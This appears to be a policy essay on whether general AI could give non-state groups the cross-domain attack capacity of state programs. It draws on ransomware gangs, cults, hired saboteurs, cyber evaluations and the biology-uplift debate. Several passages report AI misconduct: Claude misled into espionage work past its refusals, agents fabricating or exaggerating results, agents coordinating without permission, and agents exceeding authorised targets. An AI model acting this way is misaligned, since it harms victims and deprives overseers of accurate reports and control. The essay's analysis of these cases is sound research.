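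Conti, a gang that used ransomware to lock victims' files until they paid, ran much like a company, though it controlled no territory. In February 2022 Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a Ukrainian with access to its systems responded by leaking tens of thousands of its internal messages.

They describe Conti as a business with roughly 60 to 100 salaried staff at a time. It had programmers, testers, researchers who studied potential victims, negotiators and a personnel department. Many employees earned between $1,000 and $2,000 a month. Recruiters found candidates through ordinary Russian job sites, and some new staff apparently didn't realise they were working for criminals. Managers complained about turnover and unpaid bills. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that Conti took at least $180 million from victims in 2021.

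Conti illustrates both sides of Shapiro's trade-off. Its managers used chat logs to supervise people they had never met, but the logs exposed the whole organisation when they leaked. The gang could take that risk because Russia seldom prosecutes hackers who leave Russian targets alone. It closed the brand within about three months of the leak, but many of its members joined other gangs, where their skills transferred easily because the work was similar.

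Most cybercriminals don't need an organisation of that size, because they can buy what they lack. Access brokers break into company networks and sell access to them, often for a few thousand dollars or less. Ransomware developers rent out their software for a share of the ransom, and other specialists launder the money. The buyer has to combine these services but doesn't have to hire, train or supervise the providers.

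Such a market works best when the buyer can check the goods. A buyer can test a stolen password by trying to log in, and a seller whose passwords fail gets a bad reputation. Aum's leaders couldn't tell whether their own bacteria were dangerous, so a dishonest supplier could easily have cheated them. Markets also suit standard products. A criminal can rent ransomware that works on thousands of companies, but an attack like Stuxnet needs a tool built for one plant by people who know what it is for.

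### Hired by message, paid by the fire

People can also be hired online for physical work. Since 2022, Russian intelligence services and their proxies have used messaging apps to recruit people across Europe to start fires, plant devices and photograph military sites. Many of the recruits are young, short of money or already involved in petty crime. CSIS counted 3 suspected Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The Associated Press had documented about 145 incidents by the end of 2025, in a count that also includes vandalism, cyberattacks and foiled plots.

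Hired proxies often do poor work. In March 2024, men hired by Dylan Earl, a small-time British drug dealer, burned a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Earl had used Telegram to find his employers, who were linked to the Russian mercenary group Wagner. According to messages read at his trial, his contact was annoyed that the men had acted without approval. The contact said that better coordination would have done more damage and that it was now impossible to pay for the fire. Police caught Earl within weeks, and a court later sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

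In a more elaborate plot in July 2024, plotters sent parcels with hidden incendiary devices from Lithuania through DHL and DPD. Three caught fire, in Germany, Poland and Britain, and a fourth failed to ignite. The organisers had divided the job among people who each knew only a small part of it, but investigators still traced many of them.

These cases don't yield a reliable failure rate. Police announce the plots they foil, but a recruit who takes the money and does nothing may never be counted. Russia may also accept a high failure rate, because the recruits are cheap and easy to replace, and even a botched fire takes up European police time and worries the public. Such recruits would be poorly suited to a chain of attacks, since the next step might depend on a stranger acting on the right night.

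A state planned the sabotage in these cases, so they are evidence about hired labour rather than about what a non-state group can integrate. A criminal gang can use the same apps, but it would have less money, no intelligence service to choose the targets, and equally unreliable recruits.

### What nobody has joined

Without state backing, non-state groups have made a nerve agent and released it in a capital city, mass-produced rockets, and run an extortion business with a personnel department. Each effort required integration, but mostly within one domain. No such group is publicly known to have combined hacking, laboratory work and physical force in a single attack where each step enabled the next.

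Aum had the widest range of capabilities and combined them least. Its burglars, chemists, biologists and arms buyers all answered to one man, so it had a central authority, but it lacked people with time to plan across the programs because the same few leaders were running the laboratories, raising money and committing the murders. The Islamic State did combine drones with ground attacks, though it had an army and a city to practise in. Conti had competent managers but no reason to go beyond hacking, which paid very well.

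The absence of such attacks is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that non-state groups are unable to carry them out. A ransomware gang that can collect millions by locking files gains nothing from hiring a biologist, and most terrorists can kill people with a gun or a truck. Very few groups have wanted a complex attack enough to spend years on it. Of those that did, Aum is the only one whose attempt outsiders can study in detail, and its leader was unusually erratic and the police were unusually passive.

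## Which parts of a state program could general AI supply?

Aum Shinrikyo's leaders also did its chemistry, raised its money and carried out its murders, so none of them had time to coordinate the cult's many projects under one plan. A state gives that job to a large staff. General AI could do some of this work, mostly the parts people do at a computer. The table splits integrating capacity into nine functions.

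| Function | What states used | What AI has shown | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | General staffs, directorates, months of joint preparation | Dividing up large digital problems and trying many approaches | Choosing goals; plans that depend on how people behave |
| Expertise in many fields | Dozens of institutes and agencies | Good work on well-defined tasks in many desk professions | Judgement in open-ended work; tacit knowledge |
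| Translation between specialists | Directors and officers who understood both sides | Fluency in the vocabulary of many fields | Evidence from real handovers between people |
| Supervision | Ministries, commissions, the KGB | Coordinating thousands of agents | Managing people who lie, stall or quit |
| Loyalty and secrecy | Clearances, cover stories, fear | Workers whom nobody can bribe | Models that don't refuse or err; privacy from the company that runs them |
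| Procurement | State budgets, front companies | Using websites and filling in forms | Money, premises, suppliers' trust |
| Testing | Test islands, replicas, cyber ranges | Fast tests of code and proofs | Physical tests |
| People on the spot | Spies, special forces, truck drivers | Remote contact only | Bodies and personal access |
| Legal cover | Protection from the state's own police | Nothing | A government |

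### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In early September 2026, OpenAI put AI agents to work on the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents worked in groups and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down and produce unlimited speeds. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

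The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, eight to nine a second. No human organisation could start from nothing and have 10,000 specialists working together within a week. The Soviet biological weapons program took years just to complete the paperwork for its new organisations.

People still made the decisions that a program director would make. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI's staff asked some groups to prove that the equations always behave well and others to prove that they can fail. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them the new result. Later they used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share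 them with the rest. The Soviet authorities prevented this kind of sharing when they kept institutes apart.

The project also began with a rumour that somebody else had solved two of the prize problems. The rumour probably helped, since people put more effort into a problem once they think it can be solved, as the British sapphire researchers did after their Russian visitor's demonstration.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that all the text the agents wrote, on every problem they tried, would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, then the best model OpenAI sold. Navier–Stokes accounted for a little over two-fifths of that text, or about $6.5 million. On RAND's scale, this falls between the budgets of OC3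 (a criminal gang) and OC4 (a state agency) operations. But OpenAI used a more capable model that nobody outside the company could rent.

A shortage of agents is unlikely to limit state programs for long. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist worldwide. This upper bound assumes the agents run on cheap models, which would be much less capable than those OpenAI used.

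Anthropic, another leading AI company, reported a smaller effort in the same month, in which about 950 agents running its model Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre also thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. As of early October nobody knew what the enzymes did, and finding out will probably take laboratory work.

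Agents can also coordinate without permission. METR, which tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had done so.

### When does a team beat one agent?

Companies already sell small hierarchies of agents. R&D World describes Claude Science, an Anthropic product in which a coordinating agent starts specialist agents and a reviewer agent checks their citations and calculations before the user sees the results. The Soviet Health Ministry organised its secret defensive research in much the same way. A commission chose the laboratories, and lead institutes sent back faulty reports.

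Adding agents improves performance on some tasks and worsens it on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, all with the same tools and budget. On financial analysis, which divides into parts that agents can work on separately, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step changed what was possible next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent. Teams brought little or no benefit once a single agent could succeed about 45 percent of the time.

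These models are now more than a year old, and the percentages have probably changed. The pattern is likely to last longer, because each handover in a chain can lose information, and ten workers can't do ten dependent steps at once. On this evidence, AI teams would help most with the parallel parts of a cross-domain attack, such as approaching many employees of one company. Integration is hardest in the parts where each step depends on the last, and a single capable agent that remembers the whole plan might do better there than a team.

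In the same study, agents that worked separately and never checked one another's work amplified mistakes about 17 times as much as a single agent. A central coordinator reduced this to about 4 times. A group that wanted a large AI workforce would therefore also need good supervision, though an agent could provide some of it.

### Why mathematics suits agents better than covert work

Nearly all of the 10,000 agents could be wrong nearly all the time without doing any harm. A failed proof uses some electricity, nobody outside the company notices it, and the computer check reliably shows when a proof is right, so OpenAI's agents could retry almost without limit. The problem was also entirely theoretical, so no agent had to wait for anything to grow or arrive, or for anyone to trust it.

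Most covert physical work would be harder for general AI to supply. Aum's biologists couldn't tell from tests on mice whether they had made a poison. Mossad had to wait for Hezbollah to order pagers, and more planners would not have made the order come sooner. The CIA couldn't copy its spy in Maduro's inner circle. A failed attempt may also alert the target, making the next one harder.

AI agents do best on steps where they can easily and privately check whether they have succeeded. A state program has many such steps, including much of its software, logistics planning and data analysis. The distinction is not exactly between digital and physical work. Software can check much of a bridge's design before construction, and defenders may notice a failed attempt to break into a guarded network. Most of the steps that decided whether the programs in earlier sections succeeded were hard to check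 easily and privately.

### Can one system replace many experts?

States got their breadth by employing thousands of specialists. On the evidence so far, AI has broad knowledge but does uneven work with it.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as design and data work, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the best earlier models. That is a large improvement in 13 months, but a client would still reject more than half of the work.

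The research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of standard tests. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

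*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to finish their answers, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A human expert reviewing the work could easily catch this mistake. Without such a reviewer, the next agent in the chain would build on it, as Soviet teams did when they received invented results from another institute.

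Hong and colleagues found the models better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that involve judgement or picking up a style from examples. Judgement and style are close to what tacit knowledge means in an office. They dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 now did it well enough most of the time. The next model may be able to do some of the work that seems to require tacit knowledge today.

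SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, built a harder test of breadth called GDPx. It covers eleven fields, including cybersecurity, biology, law and hardware design. Fourteen specialist partners helped make its 206 tasks (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). The best model scored 12 percent when the test came out (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). That score is a reason not to assume that a system that proves famous theorems is equally good at everything else. It doesn't imply that AI fails at 88 percent of expert work, because SemiAnalysis meant the tasks to be hard for the best models.

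### Translation between specialists

General AI may be more useful for helping specialists understand each other than for replacing them. Soviet institute directors spent hours translating secret orders for uncleared staff, and biologists and explosives engineers lacked a shared technical language. Communication like this needs someone who understands both sides, and few people do.

A language model is trained on the literature of both fields. It can explain an engineer's request to a biologist at any hour and answer as many basic questions as the biologist has. It also doesn't belong to a rival agency. This could remove much of the routine effort of a handover.

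There is little direct evidence for this, because most tests measure a model working alone. Soviet specialists also shared some knowledge without ever putting it into words, so a model that translated their paperwork perfectly would still lack that knowledge. Communal knowledge presents a similar problem. A team of agents could in theory keep complete records of how it works, but people assisted by an agent would still have to learn by working together.

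### Hacking without hackers

Cyber operations are the area where AI has come closest to replacing a state's specialists. RAND first tested whether chatbots helped people solve practice hacking challenges. The participants included novices and technically skilled users, some with a background in cybersecurity. They had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. The benefit from AI was too small to be statistically significant, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

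In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to AI agents running on Anthropic's April 2026 models. The agents solved all of them, each in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The person in charge used no real knowledge of hacking and intervened mainly when a program got stuck.

The study used newer models and also had them do the work themselves instead of advising a person, so RAND's results can't show how much each change mattered. I suspect the second mattered a lot, because a novice needs tacit knowledge to carry out even good advice. An agent that does the work itself avoids this problem on a computer, but laboratory work still requires a person with skilled hands.

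The challenges also had no defender who could notice an attack and respond. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that such tests are becoming too easy to be informative. They want future tests to include active defenders, though these would cost much more.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has since used harder tests, but still without that feature. Its Zero Energy range simulates a well-secured company network with no planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours.

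The network was smaller than a typical company's and had no security staff on duty. A configuration error gave the models access to some internal resources that AISI had meant to keep from them, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Even so, a model built its own tools and did in hours what a professional team would have been paid to do not long ago.

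### Agents that run whole campaigns

One successful break-in is only part of a cyber campaign. In a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, Ee, Rosen and colleagues define *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* as systems that can plan and carry out a multi-stage campaign by themselves, at the level of today's top criminal hacking groups or state-affiliated attackers. These agents must reach at least OC3 on RAND's scale.

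The definition requires an agent that can attack well-defended networks over weeks or longer. The agent must also keep the operation going, which includes setting up its own computers, coordinating copies of itself and finding money. This second requirement resembles what Smeets calls infrastructure and organisation, the parts of a cyber unit that have little to do with exploits.

In March 2026, IAPS offered 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when such agents would become feasible. It extrapolated from the length of tasks that AI could complete, which was doubling every seven months for software tasks and every eight months for cyber tasks. IAPS called the extrapolation naive and warned that test tasks might be a poor guide to what real campaigns require.

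A lot has changed in nine months, even though that is only a little more than one doubling. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. By December, two models could reliably complete the much harder Zero Energy. OpenAI has concluded that both meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, which it defines as turning high-level objectives into novel, complete attacks on hardened targets. The 2028 date now looks too late for the first half of the definition.

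The second half is harder to assess because none of these tests required an agent to keep an operation funded and hidden for months while defenders tried to remove it. The trend lines may not help much longer either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of public models that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. If I had to choose, I would move the IAPS estimate to the early end of its range or slightly before it, mostly because the part that looked hardest to automate a year ago has been solved in simulation.

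Faster hacking might also weaken the trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* (2026) that this trade-off comes from human limits, such as how fast analysts can study targets and how many campaigns a team can run at once. AI could remove those limits, and cyberattacks might then do damage comparable to bombing. Several contributors work for companies that build AI hacking tools or sell security, so they have some incentive to see the technology as powerful.

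Staffing explains only part of the problem, though. Bahrami and colleagues also note that a government that reveals a cyber weapon to deter an enemy helps that enemy fix the flaw the weapon exploits. More staff, human or artificial, would not change that. Stuxnet took years partly because its makers needed information from inside the plant. An AI agent could have written the code sooner, but the makers would still have had to wait for a mole to get that information.

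Even an agent that fully met the IAPS definition would supply only one domain, cyber, because the definition covers software that acts through computers. Such an agent could damage machinery only if a computer controlled the machinery.

### Would AI workers be loyal?

Every secret program in this report had to worry that its own people would betray or expose it. Pasechnik and Alibek defected, a Ukrainian leaked Conti's messages, and one of Aum's leaders fled with its money. An AI agent can't be offered asylum, has no family to threaten, and doesn't reveal secrets while drunk.

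Fewer people also means fewer possible informers. If each person who knows about a plot has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, a plot involving 50 people has a 36 percent chance of staying secret, compared with 90 percent for one involving five people and many agents. The 2 percent is illustrative, but the effect would be large for any similar figure. An agent could also hold the overview of the plan, which the Soviet leadership trusted to about four people, so that each human member could know less.

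But the agents usually run on an outside provider's computers. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably by a Chinese state group, in which Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company banned the accounts and warned the victims. Shapiro's trade-off, in which every message that helps a leader control the group also helps the police, takes a new form here because the provider can read the messages.

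The campaign also shows the limits of refusals. Claude's training should have made it decline, but the hackers misled it about what the work was for. Refusals therefore work best alongside monitoring, which may catch what they miss.

A group can avoid the provider by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it then has to accept a weaker model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October was about as good at cybersecurity as the top closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The group would also have to protect its own records, and police who seized an agent that knew the whole plan would learn more from it than from any one conspirator.

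AI agents can also fail a state program unintentionally. Anthropic noted that Claude often exaggerated its results during the spying campaign and sometimes made them up, so the hackers had to check its claims. Iraq's weapons scientists also gave their superiors invented results, but they did so because they feared punishment, a motive Claude did not have.

An agent can also fail by doing more than its orders allow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether an agent facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This restraint is good for ordinary users. It would also help a covert group that could get the agent to accept its orders, because one unauthorised intrusion could expose an operation that had taken months to prepare.

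Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same way. If one refuses a task or misunderstands it, thousands of others may do the same, whereas a human staff might include somebody who disagrees. At Aum, for example, Tsuchiya objected to the choice of production method, which copies of his superior would not have done.

### What still needs people, places and a government

*Procurement* is partly office work, such as searching catalogues, comparing suppliers and filling in forms. GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6 percent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which tests this kind of ordinary computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes for each. But to sell its pagers, Mossad also needed a saleswoman whom the customer already trusted. The Soviet program could order what it needed from state factories. An AI agent could help run a company, but it can't provide the money, the building or the years of honest trading.

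General AI could likewise supply only part of the *testing*. Agents can test code thousands of times in a simulated network. But a simulation can replace the island in the Aral Sea or the rebuilt Iranian centrifuges only if somebody already knows the real system well enough to simulate it. Getting that knowledge was a large part of the work on Stuxnet.

The clearest gap in what general AI could supply is people on the ground. Bahrami and colleagues make this point about Venezuela, where cyber effects may have reduced casualties, but the United States still needed troops to seize Maduro. An AI agent can write to people, as the Binance thieves did, and it might manage more recruits than a human handler could. But Russia's hired saboteurs, though cheap, were unreliable. Better messages might have improved coordination in the London warehouse fire, but they would not have given Dylan Earl's men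 the years of joint training that special forces have.

An AI agent couldn't supply *legal cover*, which depends on how the authorities treat a program rather than on skill. A state hacker can work from an office with the same colleagues for 20 years because the local police won't intervene. An agent could draft a legal opinion for a terrorist group, but the police would still arrest the group. Protection also gives a program time to repeat failed steps and lets it train people openly within its own walls. Aum had similar protection for several years, but lost much of its progress whenever the police came near.

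AI could still matter despite these gaps. In the earlier example of eight steps that each succeed with probability 0.8, if AI made six of them certain, the probability that the whole attack succeeds would rise from 0.17 to 0.64. This gain depends on the group already having the people and places for the other two steps. If it had no way to do one of them, it would gain nothing from AI, even with 10,000 agents working on the rest.

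## Would non-state actors obtain this capacity?

An AI model that could do six of an attack's eight steps would help only a group that could get the model, could do the other two steps and wanted the result. People who discuss the spread of AI often fail to separate these conditions. A gang could gain a spy agency's hacking skills without its informants, laboratories or soldiers, and a lone attacker with good help in biology might not need a spy agency's range of capabilities.

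### How hacking skill might spread

*When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article by the IAPS researchers who defined highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, summarises their reasons for expecting states to build these agents first and criminals to get them later.

A shortage of skilled people limits cyber campaigns. Russia's cyberattacks, for example, became much cruder within weeks of its invasion of Ukraine, because its hackers had used up what they had prepared. AI agents would ease that shortage, since an attacker can run many copies at once. The cost of running AI models is also falling, and the parts of an agent (the model and the software that lets it use tools) are becoming easier to get. Eventually, a middling criminal gang might be as skilled as the National Security Agency's best hacking unit is today.

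The researchers also sketch a timeline, which they call illustrative rather than predictive. In it, the first agents cost tens of millions of dollars, so only the United States and China have them. One to three years later, countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea can afford them, and possibly organised criminals can too. Three to seven years after the first agents, most technically skilled people could run one for a few thousand dollars.

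Hacking software has spread like this before. Companies pay for a program called Cobalt Strike to imitate attacks on their own networks, but criminals use pirated copies. The security company Mandiant found Cobalt Strike in 28 percent of the intrusions it observed in 2021 and in about 15 percent in 2022.

The argument is convincing for cyber, and if anything its timeline looks slow now that models can break into a well-secured test network. But states would keep getting newer and more reliable agents, and a gang with the NSA's skills of several years earlier would face defences that had since adapted to them. Agents also can't reach a computer that has no network connection unless a person helps. Falling costs would therefore spread cyber capability, but not the ability to combine it with other capabilities.

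### Ability for people who have only the motive

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more worried about biology, and about individuals as well as groups. His argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing people on a vast scale takes both motive and ability.
2. So far, few people have had the ability, and they have seldom had the motive. Someone with a doctorate in molecular biology usually has a promising career, a stable personality and a lot to lose.
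3. A powerful AI could guide a person of average skill through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer.
4. The ability would then reach people who have the motive but lack the training and discipline.
5. Across millions of people and several years, there is a serious risk that one of them would carry out a major attack.

Amodei writes that renting such an AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". The risk at the last step depends on how many people try, as in the earlier example of many attackers trying separate routes. If 1,000 people each had a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least one success would be about 63 percent. If only ten people tried, it would be about 1 percent. Nobody knows which percentage is closer to the truth.

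Amodei thinks the best objection is that most people who want to kill strangers may not choose a biological weapon, because it could infect them too, doesn't suit their military fantasies and takes months of patience. He replies that motives can change and that some terrorists are very patient, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001. But those hijackers had an organisation with money and a safe base in Afghanistan, so although they show that patient killers exist, they are weaker evidence that such people would persevere alone with a chatbot. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible.

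Amodei also reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. How alarming that is depends on the initial likelihood, since tripling a one-in-a-million chance still leaves a very small one. Anthropic sells AI and promotes it as safe, so Amodei has some commercial incentive to believe that models are powerful and safeguards valuable, though warning that its product might help with mass murder could also hurt the company's business.

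If Amodei is right, the worst non-state attack might need little capacity to combine attacks across domains. A contagious disease spreads by itself, so the attacker would not have to coordinate hackers, spies and soldiers.

### A manual or a visiting expert?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes the third step of that argument. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, which had appeared by August 2026, describes the Soviet anthrax weapon's five-year move to Stepnogorsk. The staff there had samples and written procedures, which ran to 400 pages according to her interview with Hear This Idea, but they failed for two years. The weapon's designers then came to help, but adapting the process to the new site still took three more years and produced a weapon that was not quite the same.

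Amodei's comparison with technical support holds only if an AI could do what the visiting designers did. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks an AI is more like the 400 pages, because even flawless AI instructions "are just explicit data". A novice can't tell good advice from bad, and even an expert who can tell has to test the advice in the laboratory. Some of the necessary knowledge is also held only by a team collectively, so no individual could ask for all of it.

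An AI adviser can answer a follow-up question, which a manual can't, but it learns about the laboratory mainly from what the user notices and reports. The Soviet designers could watch people work and still needed three years. This favours Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, although the plant was trying to produce a military weapon in quantity, and Amodei's lone attacker would not need to do that much.

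*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier give false reassurance. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes acquire practical skill alone. But his work was in chemistry, where Aum Shinrikyo also did much better than in biology, and a case chosen because it succeeded can't show how many similar people failed.

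Some of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's older remarks about AI have held up better than others. Her Hear This Idea interview dates from about January 2024. George Mason University, where she teaches, summarises its point about AI as "the new tools themselves require new forms of expertise". She gave the example of a nuclear expert who asked ChatGPT about his own career and read about testimony to Congress that he had never given. Models still make things up, but agents can now search for sources, run tests and correct some of their own mistakes, so the example is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

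She also said that a tool is useless without a capable user. That is much less true of hacking than it was in 2024, now that agents have solved hard practice challenges under a supervisor who used no real hacking knowledge. It is still a good objection for laboratory work, which somebody has to do by hand. Her recent article relies mostly on that objection and on the difficulty of fitting many stages together.

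The disagreement is partly about degree. In the interview she complained that people jump to extreme conclusions about each new technology, and wanted them to ask whether it helps by half a percent or by ten percent. She agreed that ten percent would be a lot.

### Knowing the target

Before his book *Ransom War* came out in 2025, Max Smeets told the Hear This Idea podcast that to judge AI's effect, "you have to look at the entire cycle of cyber operations". After getting in, attackers still have to extend their access, stay hidden and decide what to steal or destroy.

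He was unsure whether AI would transform the search for exploits. Some people expected a revolution, while others thought the most interesting exploits would still take the best people a long time. Later progress has favoured the first view. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. It had also combined several flaws into longer attacks.

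Smeets puts more weight on knowing the target. He agrees with Rob Joyce, the former NSA hacking chief, that attackers succeed above all by understanding a network better than its owner does. When asked how to test this, he suggested comparing how well the attacker and the owner knew which of the owner's devices were connected to the internet, and which hacking tools the defences would detect. AI agents are well suited to the tedious work of finding forgotten devices, so AI progress has weakened part of this argument too. It would be much harder for an agent to learn how a particular factory's machines behave in practice. The makers of Stuxnet needed people and a test rig to do that.

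Smeets's greatest worry about AI was that criminals could now read what they stole. Before AI, a gang that took gigabytes of files from a company in Latin America could not quickly tell what they contained, especially if nobody in the gang spoke the language. Now it can quickly find whatever would embarrass the victim most. Smeets admitted he had no hard evidence of this. United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026) has since described attackers who used Claude to break into networks, set ransoms and write to victims. Using AI this way makes it easier to connect the theft with the extortion, but the whole operation still belongs to the cyber domain.

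### What attackers did in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were taking automated hacking tools meant for testing defences and running them on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models.

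The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the agency found that they exploited familiar weaknesses and that the tools offered nothing beyond what a typical attacker could already obtain. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. Ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Smeets rates hackers who invent techniques above those who copy them, and on this evidence AI had mostly helped more people use existing techniques more often.

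Three weeks earlier, the agency had sounded less certain that attacks were rising. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that software makers were finding far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both statements could be true if the autumn attackers mostly used old flaws. That would fit the NCSC's earlier forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws in unpatched systems.

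The autumn attacks may be a poor guide to 2027. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two closed models from a leading company solved the Zero Energy test, and that on 1 December the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". Criminals who rely on cheap open models were probably using much weaker ones in November, but will probably have better ones within months.

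No publicly documented attack by a non-state actor seems to have used AI to combine several domains. In February 2026 a hacker used an Anthropic chatbot to breach several Mexican government agencies, but that was only a cyberattack. The Binance thieves combined hacking with false identities, but the FBI blames a state group for the theft, and the AI tool they are known to have abused belonged to Binance. Amodei wrote in January that attackers had already used language models, though not for biological attacks.

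This absence is weak evidence. An investigator may never learn that a group used AI, particularly if the group ran an open-weight model on its own computers. Most groups also have little reason to add a second domain. Smeets notes that a ransomware campaign by Conti led a country to declare a state of emergency, so a gang can cause a national crisis with hacking alone. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. If so, better AI will first lead to more of the crimes that are already profitable.

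### What controls access?

A company can decline to sell its most capable model, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Governments can also ask for time to test models before release. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a US order in June that asks developers to give agencies 30 days for this. Compliance is voluntary, and 30 days is short compared with the preparation for any of the large operations in this report.

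Once a model is on sale, the company relies on refusals and monitoring. Anthropic adds classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers about biological weapons. Amodei says they account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. When he wrote, no law required companies to keep such programs, and he feared that competitors would drop them to save money.

Refusals are harder to get right for cybersecurity than for biological weapons, because cyber defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions, while few legitimate users need help with a biological weapon. After somebody broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but the safeguards blocked them. The staff had to use Chinese open-weight models instead, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*.

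Monitoring works best when the provider knows its customers, which is harder when they buy access through illegal resellers. Rival companies can also try to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, without stealing its files. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of trying to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. If such copying works well, a closed model's abilities can end up in an open one.

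Nobody can monitor or recall an open-weight model after release. The best open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, so restrictions on closed models mostly delay non-state actors' access to these capabilities.

### Would states gain first, and gain more?

Some states clearly benefit first. Just Security reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified systems. In June, press reports suggested that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations while the public could not use the model.

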